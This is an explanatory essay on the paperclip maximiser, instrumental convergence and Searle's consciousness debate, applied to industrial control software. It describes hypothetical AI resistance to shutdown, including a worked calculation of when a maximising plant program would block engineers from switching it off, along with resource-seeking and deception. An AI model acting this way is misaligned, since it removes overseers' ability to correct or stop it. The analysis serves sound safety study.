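# The paperclip maximiser and industrial control: whether an optimiser without a mind could be dangerous

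## The paperclip thought experiment and the question it raises

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It describes a machine with one trivial goal, making paperclips, and enough ability to pursue that goal at the expense of everything else, including human life. People die because they and the things they need to live are made of material that could become paperclips, not because the machine is malicious.

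Philosophers and AI researchers have used the example since 2003, mostly to argue about machines far more intelligent than any person. It also raises the more modest question of whether a program with no consciousness, and no judgement about what is worth doing, could cause great harm if it controlled industrial machinery. Factories, power stations and waterworks already run on software that understands nothing about what it controls.

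### Bostrom's scenario

The best-known version of the thought experiment takes up only a few lines of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University. The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in nearly every field, from scientific creativity to social skill. Paperclips first appear in a list of ways in which artificial minds may differ from human ones. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could have a single, entirely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. It would resist because a system that ranks its options by how many paperclips they lead to will give a low rank to any option that replaces its goal, since a machine with another goal would make fewer paperclips.

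The second passage describes how a well-meaning team of programmers might make a "big mistake" in designing the goal system, and how the resulting machine would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom does not describe how the machine gets from the computer to the factories, and he hardly needs to, because he assumes it has vast general intelligence, which would remove every practical obstacle. He expects a superintelligence to develop any technology that people can now foresee, including molecular manufacturing, self-copying space probes and weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. Even if it ran on an isolated computer with only a text interface, it might persuade its handlers to let it out.

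Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, because its skill covers a single domain. He thought domain-specific "superintelligences" were worth exploring too, but set them aside to concentrate on the general kind. He expected a specialised system to deal only with a restricted set of problems, while a general one would make its own plans, so that "autonomous agent" might describe it better than "tool". A program that tunes the machines in a real paperclip factory is therefore a different and weaker case than the machine in Bostrom's paper, and it needs a separate argument.

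### The dispute over the lesson

Most readers take the thought experiment as a story about a badly chosen instruction. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, tells it this way. Someone programs a machine to get as many paperclips as possible. The machine collects them, improves its own algorithms to collect more, and then buys, steals and manufactures them until, perhaps, the whole Earth is a factory. On this reading, the programmer had a harmless goal but programmed the machine badly. Bostrom draws a similar moral when he warns people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence.

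Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told the podcaster Sam Harris that he meant something else, in a conversation MIRI transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). As he remembers it, somebody had argued that humans should not constrain things smarter than themselves, because whatever those things create will be worthwhile. Yudkowsky replied that he feared a system with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system favours. Paperclips stood for anything worthless even from a very broad-minded point of view.

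He has two objections to the factory version. He thinks the first general AI will come from a laboratory that set out to build one, just as the first aeroplane came from people trying to build one, and that the laboratory's staff will not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He worries instead that the builders will choose a sensible goal and end up with a machine that pursues something else, because it is technically hard to give a system a particular goal, keep that goal in place and have the system carry it out in the real world.

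Researchers call it an outer alignment failure when people specify the wrong goal, and an inner alignment failure when they specify one goal but the system's internal processes settle on another. Because of this distinction, the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, renamed the paperclip maximiser. In its reference entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* (2023), the machine fills the universe with molecular squiggles. Nobody would ask for those, so the new name is less likely to suggest that the problem is a foolish instruction.

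Bostrom's text doesn't clearly fit either reading. It contains no factory owner who asks for paperclips, and it mentions factories only at the end. He blames a design mistake, which is closer to outer alignment failure, but a training method that produces an unintended goal would also be a design mistake. The difference matters in practice for industrial software. When an engineer writes the objective by hand, the most likely problem is an omission, which a colleague can look for, but when the system acquires its goal through training, a colleague may read the written objective carefully and find nothing wrong.

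It is unclear who used the example first. Yudkowsky wrote of a machine "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in a message to the Extropians mailing list dated 11 March 2003. Bostrom's paper appeared in a conference volume the same year, but authors often finish such papers months before publication, so the date of the message does not show who had the idea first. Bostrom cites two works by Yudkowsky on other points but credits nobody for the paperclips. When Harris asked about the origin, Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me", then conceded that it could still be Bostrom. Editors at the AI Alignment Forum first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men around 2003, then Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. If the idea did come up in conversation, the archives may never show who had it first.

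### From the maximiser to ordinary software

LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* (2025), an entry that Yudkowsky helped to edit on a forum about reasoning and AI, gives the machine an exact definition. The value of an outcome grows in proportion to the number of paperclips and to how long each one lasts. If n paperclips ever exist, and the first lasts t₁ seconds, the second t₂ and so on, then the utility is

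U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

and the machine carries out whichever action has the highest expected U, that is, the highest average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The definition also allows for a limited machine that cannot examine every possible action. Such a machine need only compare the actions whose consequences it has worked out, and choose the one that it predicts will lead to more paperclips.

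The formula has no term for people, so a plan that kills them loses no points unless their deaths reduce the number of paperclips. It has no term for feelings or reasons either. In his conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky similarly argues that how many paperclips a policy leads to, and which policy leads to a great many, are questions of fact. He says a system that keeps answering these questions and acting on the answers is already a complete paperclip maximiser.

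Much simpler programs have the same structure. An optimiser is a program that searches for the actions or settings that make a given measure, called its objective, as large or as small as possible. A car's route planner is an optimiser whose objective is usually travel time. It will choose the fastest route even if that route runs past a school, unless somebody has included schools in the objective.

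A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to another goal. If a father is driving to the chemist for his daughter's medicine, his final goal is her recovery. Finding the car keys is an instrumental goal, which he would drop if a neighbour offered him a lift.

A narrow program handles one kind of task, with a limited set of inputs and actions. It can still be very good at that task. The calculator on a phone is superhuman at arithmetic, as Harris remarks to Yudkowsky, and it can do nothing else. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Today the word often refers to a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that can use tools such as a web browser. Software that compares flights, books one and enters it in a calendar is an agent, but software that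 only lists the flights is not. A program can be both narrow and an agent, like the one that has a robot vacuum cleaner map a room, clean it and return to its charger.

Non-sapient means without consciousness and without judgement about what is worth doing. Consciousness here means subjective experience, in the sense that there is something it is like to be the system. An alarm clock that rings at six on a public holiday presumably feels nothing, and it cannot consider whether anyone ought to get up. Consciousness and judgement need not occur together. A newborn baby very probably has experiences but cannot yet weigh up what is worth doing, and we can at least imagine a program that weighs up goals well but experiences nothing. Bostrom's scenario does not depend on whether the machine is conscious; he mentions the inner conscious life of an artificial intellect only with the proviso "if it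 has one".

An industrial control system consists of the computers, networks and devices that monitor and command machinery. Many engineers use the wider term operational technology (OT). Central heating works on the same principle at a household scale. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the number on the dial and switches the boiler on or off. A chemical plant has far more sensors and valves, and several layers of equipment between an office computer and a pump.

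### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. This thesis is the usual answer to people who, on first hearing of the paperclip maximiser, often object that anything so clever would notice how pointless its goal was.

"Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without changing its position on the other. "Intelligence" here means only the ability to solve problems effectively. *arguing orthogonality published form*, an essay on the thesis, proposes "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" as better terms. Someone who includes wisdom or kindness in the meaning of "intelligence" will find the thesis false, but only because of that definition.

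Yudkowsky imagines a wealthy visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for each paperclip. People would find effective ways to make enormous numbers of paperclips. They would keep growing food and doing research, since starvation and ignorance would slow production, and they would defend themselves against attack. None of this planning depends on the payment, so a system that pursued paperclips for their own sake could use the same plans and carry them out just as well.

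The argument is that such a system is possible. It gives no reason to think anyone is likely to build one, and its defenders qualify even the claim that it is possible. Bostrom states the thesis "with some caveats". Yudkowsky grants that humans' values may change as they become smarter, so intelligence and values are not independent in every kind of mind. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, questions the theory from four directions, including moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. If there are, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover them and act on them.

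Most of this debate does not apply to a narrow program. Nobody expects a route planner to reject the goal of minimising travel time on moral grounds, because it cannot consider the matter. In the conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of listener. Those who respect intelligence find it easy to imagine a powerful machine but hard to imagine one that cares only about paperclips. Those who think of AI as lifeless machinery that does what it is told can easily imagine the paperclip goal, but doubt that such a machine could ever become powerful. The second doubt applies to a non-sapient program in a factory. It is easy to accept that the program would pursue a single goal, but anyone who calls it dangerous must show how it could do large-scale damage.

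### The five links

The danger depends on a chain of five links:

1. An objective. The program must pursue a measure that leaves out something people care about, such as the safety of the workers near a machine.
2. Subgoals that follow from it. To threaten more than its own task, the program must also pursue means such as staying in operation or gaining resources. The claim that systems with very different final goals would share such means is known as instrumental convergence.
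3. Access. The program needs a route, over a network or through a direct connection, to the computers that run machinery.
4. Command of machinery. Reaching a computer in a plant is not yet control of the plant. The equipment must carry out the program's orders, and the separate safety systems must fail to prevent the damage.
5. Scale. Harm at one site has to spread, or to recur at a great many sites, before it becomes a global catastrophe.

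In Bostrom's scenario, the designers make a mistake, and the machine's general superintelligence provides everything else needed for a disaster. A narrow program lacks that general ability, so whatever else it needs to cause a disaster must come from the company that installed it, an attacker, or weaknesses in the plant.

The AI Alignment Forum entry allows for a middle case. If society became heavily automated, a system on the borderline of general intelligence might take over using some "relatively narrow-domain trick". The entry does not describe the trick, and such a system would be far more capable than a program that adjusts furnace temperatures.

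An optimiser can do lesser harm even if some of the links are missing. A company that connects one directly to its furnaces has chosen to give it access and command, and a faulty objective could then lead it to wreck a furnace without any subgoals. To end the world, the program would also need the second and fifth links, or people would have to repeat the company's mistake on an enormous scale.

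## Whether an optimiser must be conscious to be dangerous

Consciousness is not one of the five links. The Berkeley philosopher John Searle thought that no computer could set out to destroy us without being conscious. He argued this in 2014 in The New York Review of Books, in a review of *Superintelligence*, the book in which Bostrom developed the ideas of his earlier papers.

### Searle's argument

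The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Computers have no beliefs, desires or motivations.
2. A machine that set out on its own to destroy humanity would need beliefs, desires and motivations.
3. So no computer will set out on its own to destroy humanity.

Searle denied that computers have beliefs because of a thought experiment he had published in 1980, the Chinese room. In the version he wrote for Scientific American in 1990, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book. People outside hand him symbols, and he follows the rules to hand other symbols back. The rule book is so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. He might reply that his favourite colour is blue, though he also likes green, with no idea that anyone had asked about colours. Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same position, because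 it handles symbols according to rules that don't supply any meaning.

In the 2014 review, Searle added that computers do not even compute unless somebody interprets them. A person who adds 2 and 2 in her head is really adding, but a pocket calculator's electrical states count as addition only because people read them that way. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), a blog post that reproduces the passage, treats this as little more than a quibble over words. It argues that if engineers built a thinking machine out of ordinary circuits, the machine would be arguing the point with us whatever we called its activity.

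Searle thought that an artificial brain might be conscious, even if it was not alive, provided it reproduced whatever causes consciousness in real brains. Similarly, an artificial heart pumps blood although it contains no muscle. But he thought a program that only simulated a brain would not be conscious, just as a computer model of a heart does not pump blood.

Searle also considered the objection that appropriate behaviour should be enough, and Hibbard (2014) quotes his answer in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. Searle wrote that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that if a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, nobody need care whether it is conscious. But he argued that the fear of a malicious superintelligence depends on the malice being real, which it cannot be unless the machine is conscious.

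That answer narrows the conclusion considerably, because it addresses only malice. Searle even found it easy to imagine robots that kill every human they recognise, provided that a conscious person had programmed them to do it. So he accepted that machines without minds could kill many people, and denied only that they would do so without a person having decided on it.

Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life at Tufts University, accepts Searle's case but draws a more comforting conclusion. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, he allows that people may misuse computers, as they misuse other tools, but says that the best computers are no more likely to rise up than tables and chairs. The comparison with furniture is weak because a chess program, unlike a table, selects actions based on where they lead, whether or not it wants anything.

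### The replies

Researchers still disagree about whether a computer could have a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that every claim about conscious AI depends on assumptions about what consciousness is, and that nobody knows how much of the brain's physical detail matters. Searle's critics did not have to settle this, because they mostly attacked his other premise, that a machine needs real desires before it can set out to destroy us.

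Searle wrote, in a remark about how to build an artificial brain, that the inner processes are what matter and that if they are wrong, the resulting behaviour is irrelevant. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks Searle "has this backwards". The remark may be right as advice on how to make a mind, but it fails as a guide to safety, because a pedestrian has reason to care only about what a driverless car does, not about what, if anything, it feels. Hibbard lists dangers that involve no malice, such as a computer that falsifies its own observations or manipulates the people whose approval it needs.

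According to MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, Searle argued against a different scenario from Bostrom's. In Bostrom's scenario, software gets better at predicting and planning, and goes on producing whichever actions its planning method ranks highest. In the one Searle argued against, software grows more intelligent and therefore more human, acquires pride or anger, and rebels. A footnote in Bostrom's book sets aside "true intentionality", the capacity of a mind to have thoughts about something, as irrelevant to the book's concerns, but Searle's review does not discuss this footnote.

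Searle had also written that Deep Blue never literally played chess against Garry Kasparov, because it was not conscious of anything. MIRI asks the reader to imagine standing on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue moves a robotic knight that crushes people. Someone in that position would want to know how good Deep Blue is at winning, regardless of whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

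In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts Searle's view of computers for the sake of argument and tries to show that it does not rule out an uprising. He starts from Searle's admission that a program could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A woman can come to believe that Manchester United will win the league, or come to want humanity dead. If Searle is right, her computer duplicate has no beliefs or desires, but it must contain structures that have the same effects on behaviour. Häggström calls these z-beliefs and z-desires, after the philosophers' zombie, a being that acts like a person but feels nothing. The duplicate can form a z-desire to match any new desire the woman can form, and act on it.

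Häggström's other, more ordinary example is a chess program that scores positions with a formula and adjusts the numbers in the formula by playing many fast games against itself. After enough games it may give high scores to positions with both rooks on the c-file, and it will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. In Häggström's terms, the program has formed a z-desire about rooks as a means to winning. This is good evidence that new instrumental goals can arise without consciousness, but poor evidence about what those goals will be outside a game, since a chess program can only make chess moves. Häggström extends the argument to the paperclip maximiser by assuming superintelligence.

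The philosopher David Chalmers addressed Searle's older argument in a 2010 paper on machines that exceed human intelligence. He rejects the premise that computers must lack minds, because he thinks a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have a mind. But his case for the importance of such machines does not depend on this, because he defines intelligence by behaviour alone, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. Systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

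A stipulation cannot show that those outputs are possible without consciousness. MIRI concedes that a machine might need something like human consciousness to match people at planning and at predicting other minds, since nobody knows what consciousness does for us. If so, non-conscious machines could not match people at these tasks, and Searle would have a much better reason for his reassurance than the one he gave. But he could hardly have used this argument, because he admitted that a program might duplicate everything a brain does outwardly.

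If computers cannot have minds, no computer will ever hate anyone, and predictions of revolt by resentful machines are mistaken. People will be to blame for any disaster, and nobody needs to worry about the computer's welfare. But the machine is likely to do the same things either way. MIRI compares this with advice about bears, which hikers can follow without knowing whether bears are conscious.

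In *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014), the communication scholar Ned O'Gorman agrees with Searle that computers have no psychology, but he worries that people already treat them as though they did. This could be dangerous in industrial control, because an operator who thinks the software "knows" the plant may be slow to overrule it.

### Four meanings of "sapient"

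Much of the quarrel comes from using one word for several abilities. When people ask whether a machine is sapient, they may have in mind any of these:

- Experience is consciousness, which a frightened mouse very probably has.
- Understanding is a grasp of what words or symbols mean. The man in the Chinese room has experience but does not understand the Chinese.
- Judgement is the ability to consider whether a goal is worth pursuing, or whether an instruction, taken literally, is what anybody wanted.
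- Goal-directed behaviour is the selection of actions because they lead to a particular result.

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky uses "aim" to mean goal-directed behaviour. The chess computer Deep Blue calculates where each move could lead and favours moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. In that sense it aims at checkmate, though it does not desire it as a person desires food.

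Searle used "understanding" to mean a grasp of meaning. A program can lack this and still have a working model that lets it predict the results of an action well. Weather forecasts, for example, come from a working model of the atmosphere, and nobody thinks the computer running it grasps what rain is.

The program needs none of these abilities to have an objective, the first link in the chain, because a person can write one down. A bad objective is dangerous because the program lacks judgement. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley whom MIRI quotes, points out that if a program can adjust n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if a program plans delivery rounds to maximise parcels per day and its objective leaves out the length of the driver's breaks, the highest-scoring plan has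 no breaks, and a human dispatcher would see at once that something was wrong with it.

Subgoals require goal-directed behaviour and a working model good enough to predict, for example, that a switched-off machine will not finish its task. Even deception can be defined without reference to a mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines it as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what the model outputs.

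The program would need a working model of computer networks to get into the machinery by itself, but it needs no abilities to gain access if a company connects it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had criticised in the same review, made a related point in his letter of reply to The New York Review of Books. He agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think, but wrote that they replace people anyway because we have rebuilt our surroundings to suit them. The pressing problem, he wrote, is what those surroundings allow the systems to achieve.

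An optimiser does not need to be conscious to control industrial equipment, because a valve opens when the right signal arrives, whatever the sender's state of mind. Defeating a safety system on purpose would take a working model of the plant, but a fault can defeat one by accident. Harm can also spread widely without any understanding behind it. A computer virus can copy itself onto thousands of machines, and a faulty update can reach every factory that uses the same software.

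None of these steps therefore requires conscious experience, unless good planning depends on it. They also don't require understanding in Searle's sense, so this report leaves the question of whether language models understand instructions to the discussion of narrow programs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Searle's first example of a task for which behaviour is enough was flying aeroplanes. The Boeing 737 MAX had control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which took its reading from one sensor at a time. When that sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

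On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a sensor gave a false reading to MCAS, the flight-control software. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it up, and MCAS pushed it down again. Both aircraft crashed, killing 189 and 157 people. The software was one of several causes. Indonesian investigators also found faults in the Lion Air aircraft's maintenance and the crew's response, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

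These deaths show that software without a mind can do harm, which Searle never denied. But MCAS was not an optimiser, since it did not search for anything. It followed a fixed rule, much as a thermostat does, and it seemed to struggle with the pilots because the rule took effect again each time its conditions recurred.

The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, the day before the crash. That crew cut off power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, flew on and landed safely. MCAS had no way to respond, whereas an optimiser with the goal of keeping the nose down and a working model of the cockpit would have had a reason to stop the crew or find another way to lower the nose. Boeing later changed the software so that it compares two sensors and acts only once for each high reading. A repair of that kind works because MCAS cannot adapt to get around it.

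In 2012, defective code in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made millions of automatic trading decisions over 45 minutes and lost $440 million, as MIRI recounts. The software efficiently did what nobody had intended, but nothing in the case suggests that it pursued the losses or resisted attempts to stop them.

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) gives an example closer to an optimiser. YouTube's recommendation software had engagement as its objective and, according to the paper, promoted controversy and misinformation to increase it. Researchers dispute how much harm this did. If the paper's account is right, a program searching for whatever scored highest produced a result its owners had not asked for. But the example does not show a program resisting correction.

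### Corporations as maximisers

Some writers think paperclip maximisers already exist in the form of corporations or financial markets. Loukides (2019), in *Maximizing paper clips*, reports the novelist Charles Stross's claim that modern corporations are paperclip maximisers because they maximise their share price regardless of the harm to people or the environment. The publisher Tim O'Reilly makes a similar argument about financial markets. He is less afraid that the software will fail than that it will work properly, maximising short-term returns and ignoring everything else. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also compared corporations to the paperclip maximiser in 2017, describing them as machines without insight.

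The comparison fails as evidence that an optimiser needs no mind, because corporations consist of conscious people. Loukides describes business systems as "old-fashioned human wetware" that meets in conference rooms. Every harmful decision a company makes passes through somebody who understands what the words mean and could, at least in principle, ask whether the plan was good. Searle could therefore accept everything Stross says about corporations and keep both his premises.

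If an organisation made of people with judgement can still pursue a bad objective, giving a machine experience, or even judgement, would not be enough to make it safe. Chiang granted that the people who run companies presumably have insight, but thought capitalism did not reward them for using it.

A firm also differs from a program in practice, because its employees can refuse an order, resign, strike or talk to a journalist, and a court can send a director to prison. Partly for these reasons, few firms consistently maximise a single number. A company that replaces its shift managers with an optimiser removes some of the people who might have refused an order.

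### Whether non-conscious AI would be safer

Searle thought that a machine without consciousness could not turn on us by itself. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel claims more cautiously that such a machine would be less likely to do so, provided everyone could be sure it was not conscious. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes designs to which it would be hard to apply any theory of consciousness. He models them on a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output and does almost nothing in between. Training a shallower network to imitate a deep one would bring existing AI closer to a lookup table, as would replacing some of a network's calculations with stored tables.

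Such proof would be valuable because present estimates vary widely. Hoel cites recent work in which the estimated probability that a system is conscious ranged from 1 to 80 per cent, depending on the assumptions.

Hoel's safety argument is about what an AI might conclude about its own moral importance. A system that believed itself conscious could object to being shut down for its own sake, or seek power to protect its welfare. It might regard itself as a "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a being that gains so much more from resources than anyone else that maximising total happiness would mean giving it everything. Hoel fears that such an AI, or people who believed it was conscious, could decide that replacing humanity was morally right. A system with good reason to believe it was not conscious would have no such grounds.

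The system must itself believe that it is not conscious, and the belief must be justified. Hoel warns that just training an AI to say it is not conscious might encourage deception or other misaligned behaviour. He hopes that a system that knew how it was built would accept this. The safety benefit is still a prediction, and he proposes experiments to test whether the belief changes the system's behaviour.

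He concedes that serious risks would remain. A self-improving system might deceive people in ways they couldn't detect, or exploit flaws in its reward measure faster than anyone could correct them. People could still use AI for dangerous purposes. And a non-conscious AI might resist shutdown for unselfish reasons, for instance if it concluded that staying on served the greater good.

The paperclip maximiser is one of these remaining risks. Its objective depends only on the number of paperclips, which a proof that it has no experiences would not change. Hoel's designs are also meant to preserve the original system's behaviour, exactly or approximately, so any improvement in safety has to come from changing what the AI believes about itself. A narrow program that sets furnace temperatures has no beliefs about its own moral importance to correct. If its objective leaves out the people near the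 furnace, it will send the same commands after Hoel's treatment as before.

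## How one objective can lead to resource-seeking and resistance to shutdown

A paperclip maximiser compares plans by how many clips they lead to. It would rank staying switched on and collecting steel highly, even if nobody told it to do either, because it cannot make clips without electricity and steel. The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that machines with very different goals would do the same. If so, a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm, and people could predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its goal.

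### The proposed subgoals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems can be harmful even if their goals are harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Goal-seeking systems would model their own operation and improve themselves. Omohundro also expected almost all of them to protect their utility functions from modification and their measures of success from corruption, guard themselves against harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He thought a few exceptional systems would want to change their own utility functions.

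The word "drive" suggests an urge such as hunger, which a machine without consciousness could not feel. Bostrom preferred to speak of instrumental reasons. He pointed out that we would not normally say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, yet they do it, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of many other things they want. In *The Superintelligent Will* he described five subgoals that he expected to help with almost any final goal:

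- Self-preservation. Most goals lie partly in the future, and an agent that still exists then can do something to achieve them.
- Keeping the same final goal. A change of goal would cost a paperclip maximiser paperclips, but it can still revise its subgoals freely as it learns more.
- Greater intelligence. An agent that predicts and plans better is more likely to succeed at whatever it is doing, and most kinds of information help in the same way.
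- Better technology. More efficient methods turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resources. Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project, and any surplus can go into backup systems and defences.

Bostrom qualified most of these claims. A program that can copy itself might not need to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with its goal keeps running. An agent whose goals others can inspect might deliberately change them, for instance by adopting a final goal of keeping its promises, so that others will trade with it. Intelligence also takes resources to maintain. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. An agent without an easy way to gather resources, or to turn them into something useful, may do better to use what it already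 has to pursue its goal.

The most extreme behaviour in Bostrom's paper is unlimited resource acquisition by a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Such a machine could build one self-copying space probe and let its descendants gather material from other solar systems. This would use so few of the machine's own resources that even slight benefits would justify it. A program that runs a factory has no comparably easy way to acquire more.

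### Useful, pursued, and pursued to a catastrophic degree

Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains an inference. He says that certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a third. Applied to power, they are:

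1. Power is useful. Having it would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Agents pursue power. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to try to get it.
3. Agents pursue power to a catastrophic degree. They would be likely to seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its own future.

Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want to be paid for their work, but few rob banks to get more money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. So evidence that power is useful does not show that an agent will pursue it, let alone sacrifice everything else to get it.

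In *Instrumental Divergence*, another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, gives a reason unrelated to morality. A billion dollars might help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail.

Only Gallow's reason for not seeking power could restrain a paperclip maximiser. Thorstad's concern for fairness would not, because the maximiser's formula has no term for it. But the maximiser would still have to weigh what it gives up to gain power, since gaining power takes time away from making paperclips.

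### The sum for a paperclip plant

Suppose a program runs a plant to make as many clips as possible. The plant makes 1,000 clips an hour for 8,000 hours, about eleven months of continuous running. The engineers will switch the plant off at the start with probability p, in which case it makes none. The program can prevent this, but doing so would lose 100 hours of output. The numbers are invented, but any such choice has the same form.

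If the program does nothing, the expected number of clips is

8,000,000 × (1 − p)

and if it prevents the shutdown, the plant runs for the remaining 7,900 hours and makes

7,900 × 1,000 = 7,900,000

clips for certain. Prevention gives the higher score when 7,900,000 is greater than 8,000,000 × (1 − p), which happens whenever p is greater than 0.0125, or 1.25%.

If the chance of a shutdown is 1%, the program leaves the switch alone, because its expected output is 7.92 million clips, compared with 7.9 million if it prevents the shutdown. If the chance is 5%, leaving the switch alone lowers expected output to 7.6 million, so a pure maximiser will prevent the shutdown to gain 300,000 clips. The same calculation would justify a 100-hour maintenance stop to avoid a 5% risk of a breakdown that would end the run. The objective doesn't distinguish between a worn bearing and an engineer who has decided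 to stop the plant.

The rate of 1,000 clips an hour cancels out of the comparison. If preventing shutdown takes c of T total hours, the threshold is c/T, whether the plant makes paperclips, bottles or vaccine doses. This is a very small example of instrumental convergence, because programs with different products would all interfere with the switch under the same conditions.

The threshold depends heavily on those conditions. It would rise from 1.25% to 50% if preventing the shutdown took 4,000 hours. If the engineers instead planned to switch the plant off halfway through the run rather than at the start, only 4,000 hours of output would be at stake, and the threshold would be 2.5%.

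The example also assumes that prevention always works. Suppose a failed attempt would alert the engineers, who would then certainly switch the plant off. With p at 5%, the attempt would need more than a 96.2% chance of success to score higher than doing nothing. If the program's chances were lower, because it was clumsy or its engineers were watchful, it would score higher by leaving the switch alone. The engineers could learn very little from this good behaviour about what the program would do once its chances improved.

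Resource-seeking follows from the same arithmetic. If the program spends 100 hours building a second production line that doubles the output, the plant will make 15.8 million clips in the remaining 7,900 hours. Even an extension that added 13 clips an hour would just make up for the production lost in those 100 hours. The objective sets no point at which the plant is large enough, although a capped, short-term or penalised objective would change the calculation.

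In Thorstad's terms, the example supports the claim about pursuit, but only for a program that actually maximises the number of clips and can interfere with the switch. It does not support the catastrophic claim. The program gives up 100 hours of production to keep one plant running, and whether it would do anything worse depends on what else it could do and how much production it would lose by doing it.

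### Taking resources from places the agent does not value

A plant's surroundings also contain resources, but the objective may give no value to the surroundings themselves. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this situation mathematically by dividing the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and it can use resources from one region to act in another. The agent values each region's final state and picks the plan with the highest total value.

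The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan will still take resources from the region if the agent can get more out than it puts in, and if those resources allow a better result elsewhere than it could achieve without them. Giving the region some value does not necessarily protect it, because the gain elsewhere may be larger than the loss there.

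They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or spoiled. The agent can burn a bit, which spoils it permanently and yields one unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It scores only for 1s. If it gives no value to one region, and there are enough 0s left to change elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all the bits in that region except perhaps one. Anyone who liked a region as it was would be little better off if the agent did value it, since the agent would turn its bits into 1s or burn them.

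Some critics argue that space contains so much energy that a powerful machine would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the machine would still have reason to take Earth's resources, as long as doing so yielded more than it used up. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds roughly 100 million more. Other critics expect intelligent machines to trade with people. In the model, an agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would.

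This argument concludes that the agent would be catastrophic, but it assumes most of what would make it so. The agent finds the best of all possible plans, and it threatens people only if it can strip the region where they live and they cannot prevent it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real programs cannot maximise like this, and that their theorems may have little bearing on which plans a limited program would find. The model also handles shutdown awkwardly, because the agent is outside the universe it acts on. For industrial software, the theorems support the warning that if a program could effectively take resources from outside the plant while using few of its own, an objective that ignored the outside would not stop it.

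### Counting possible goals

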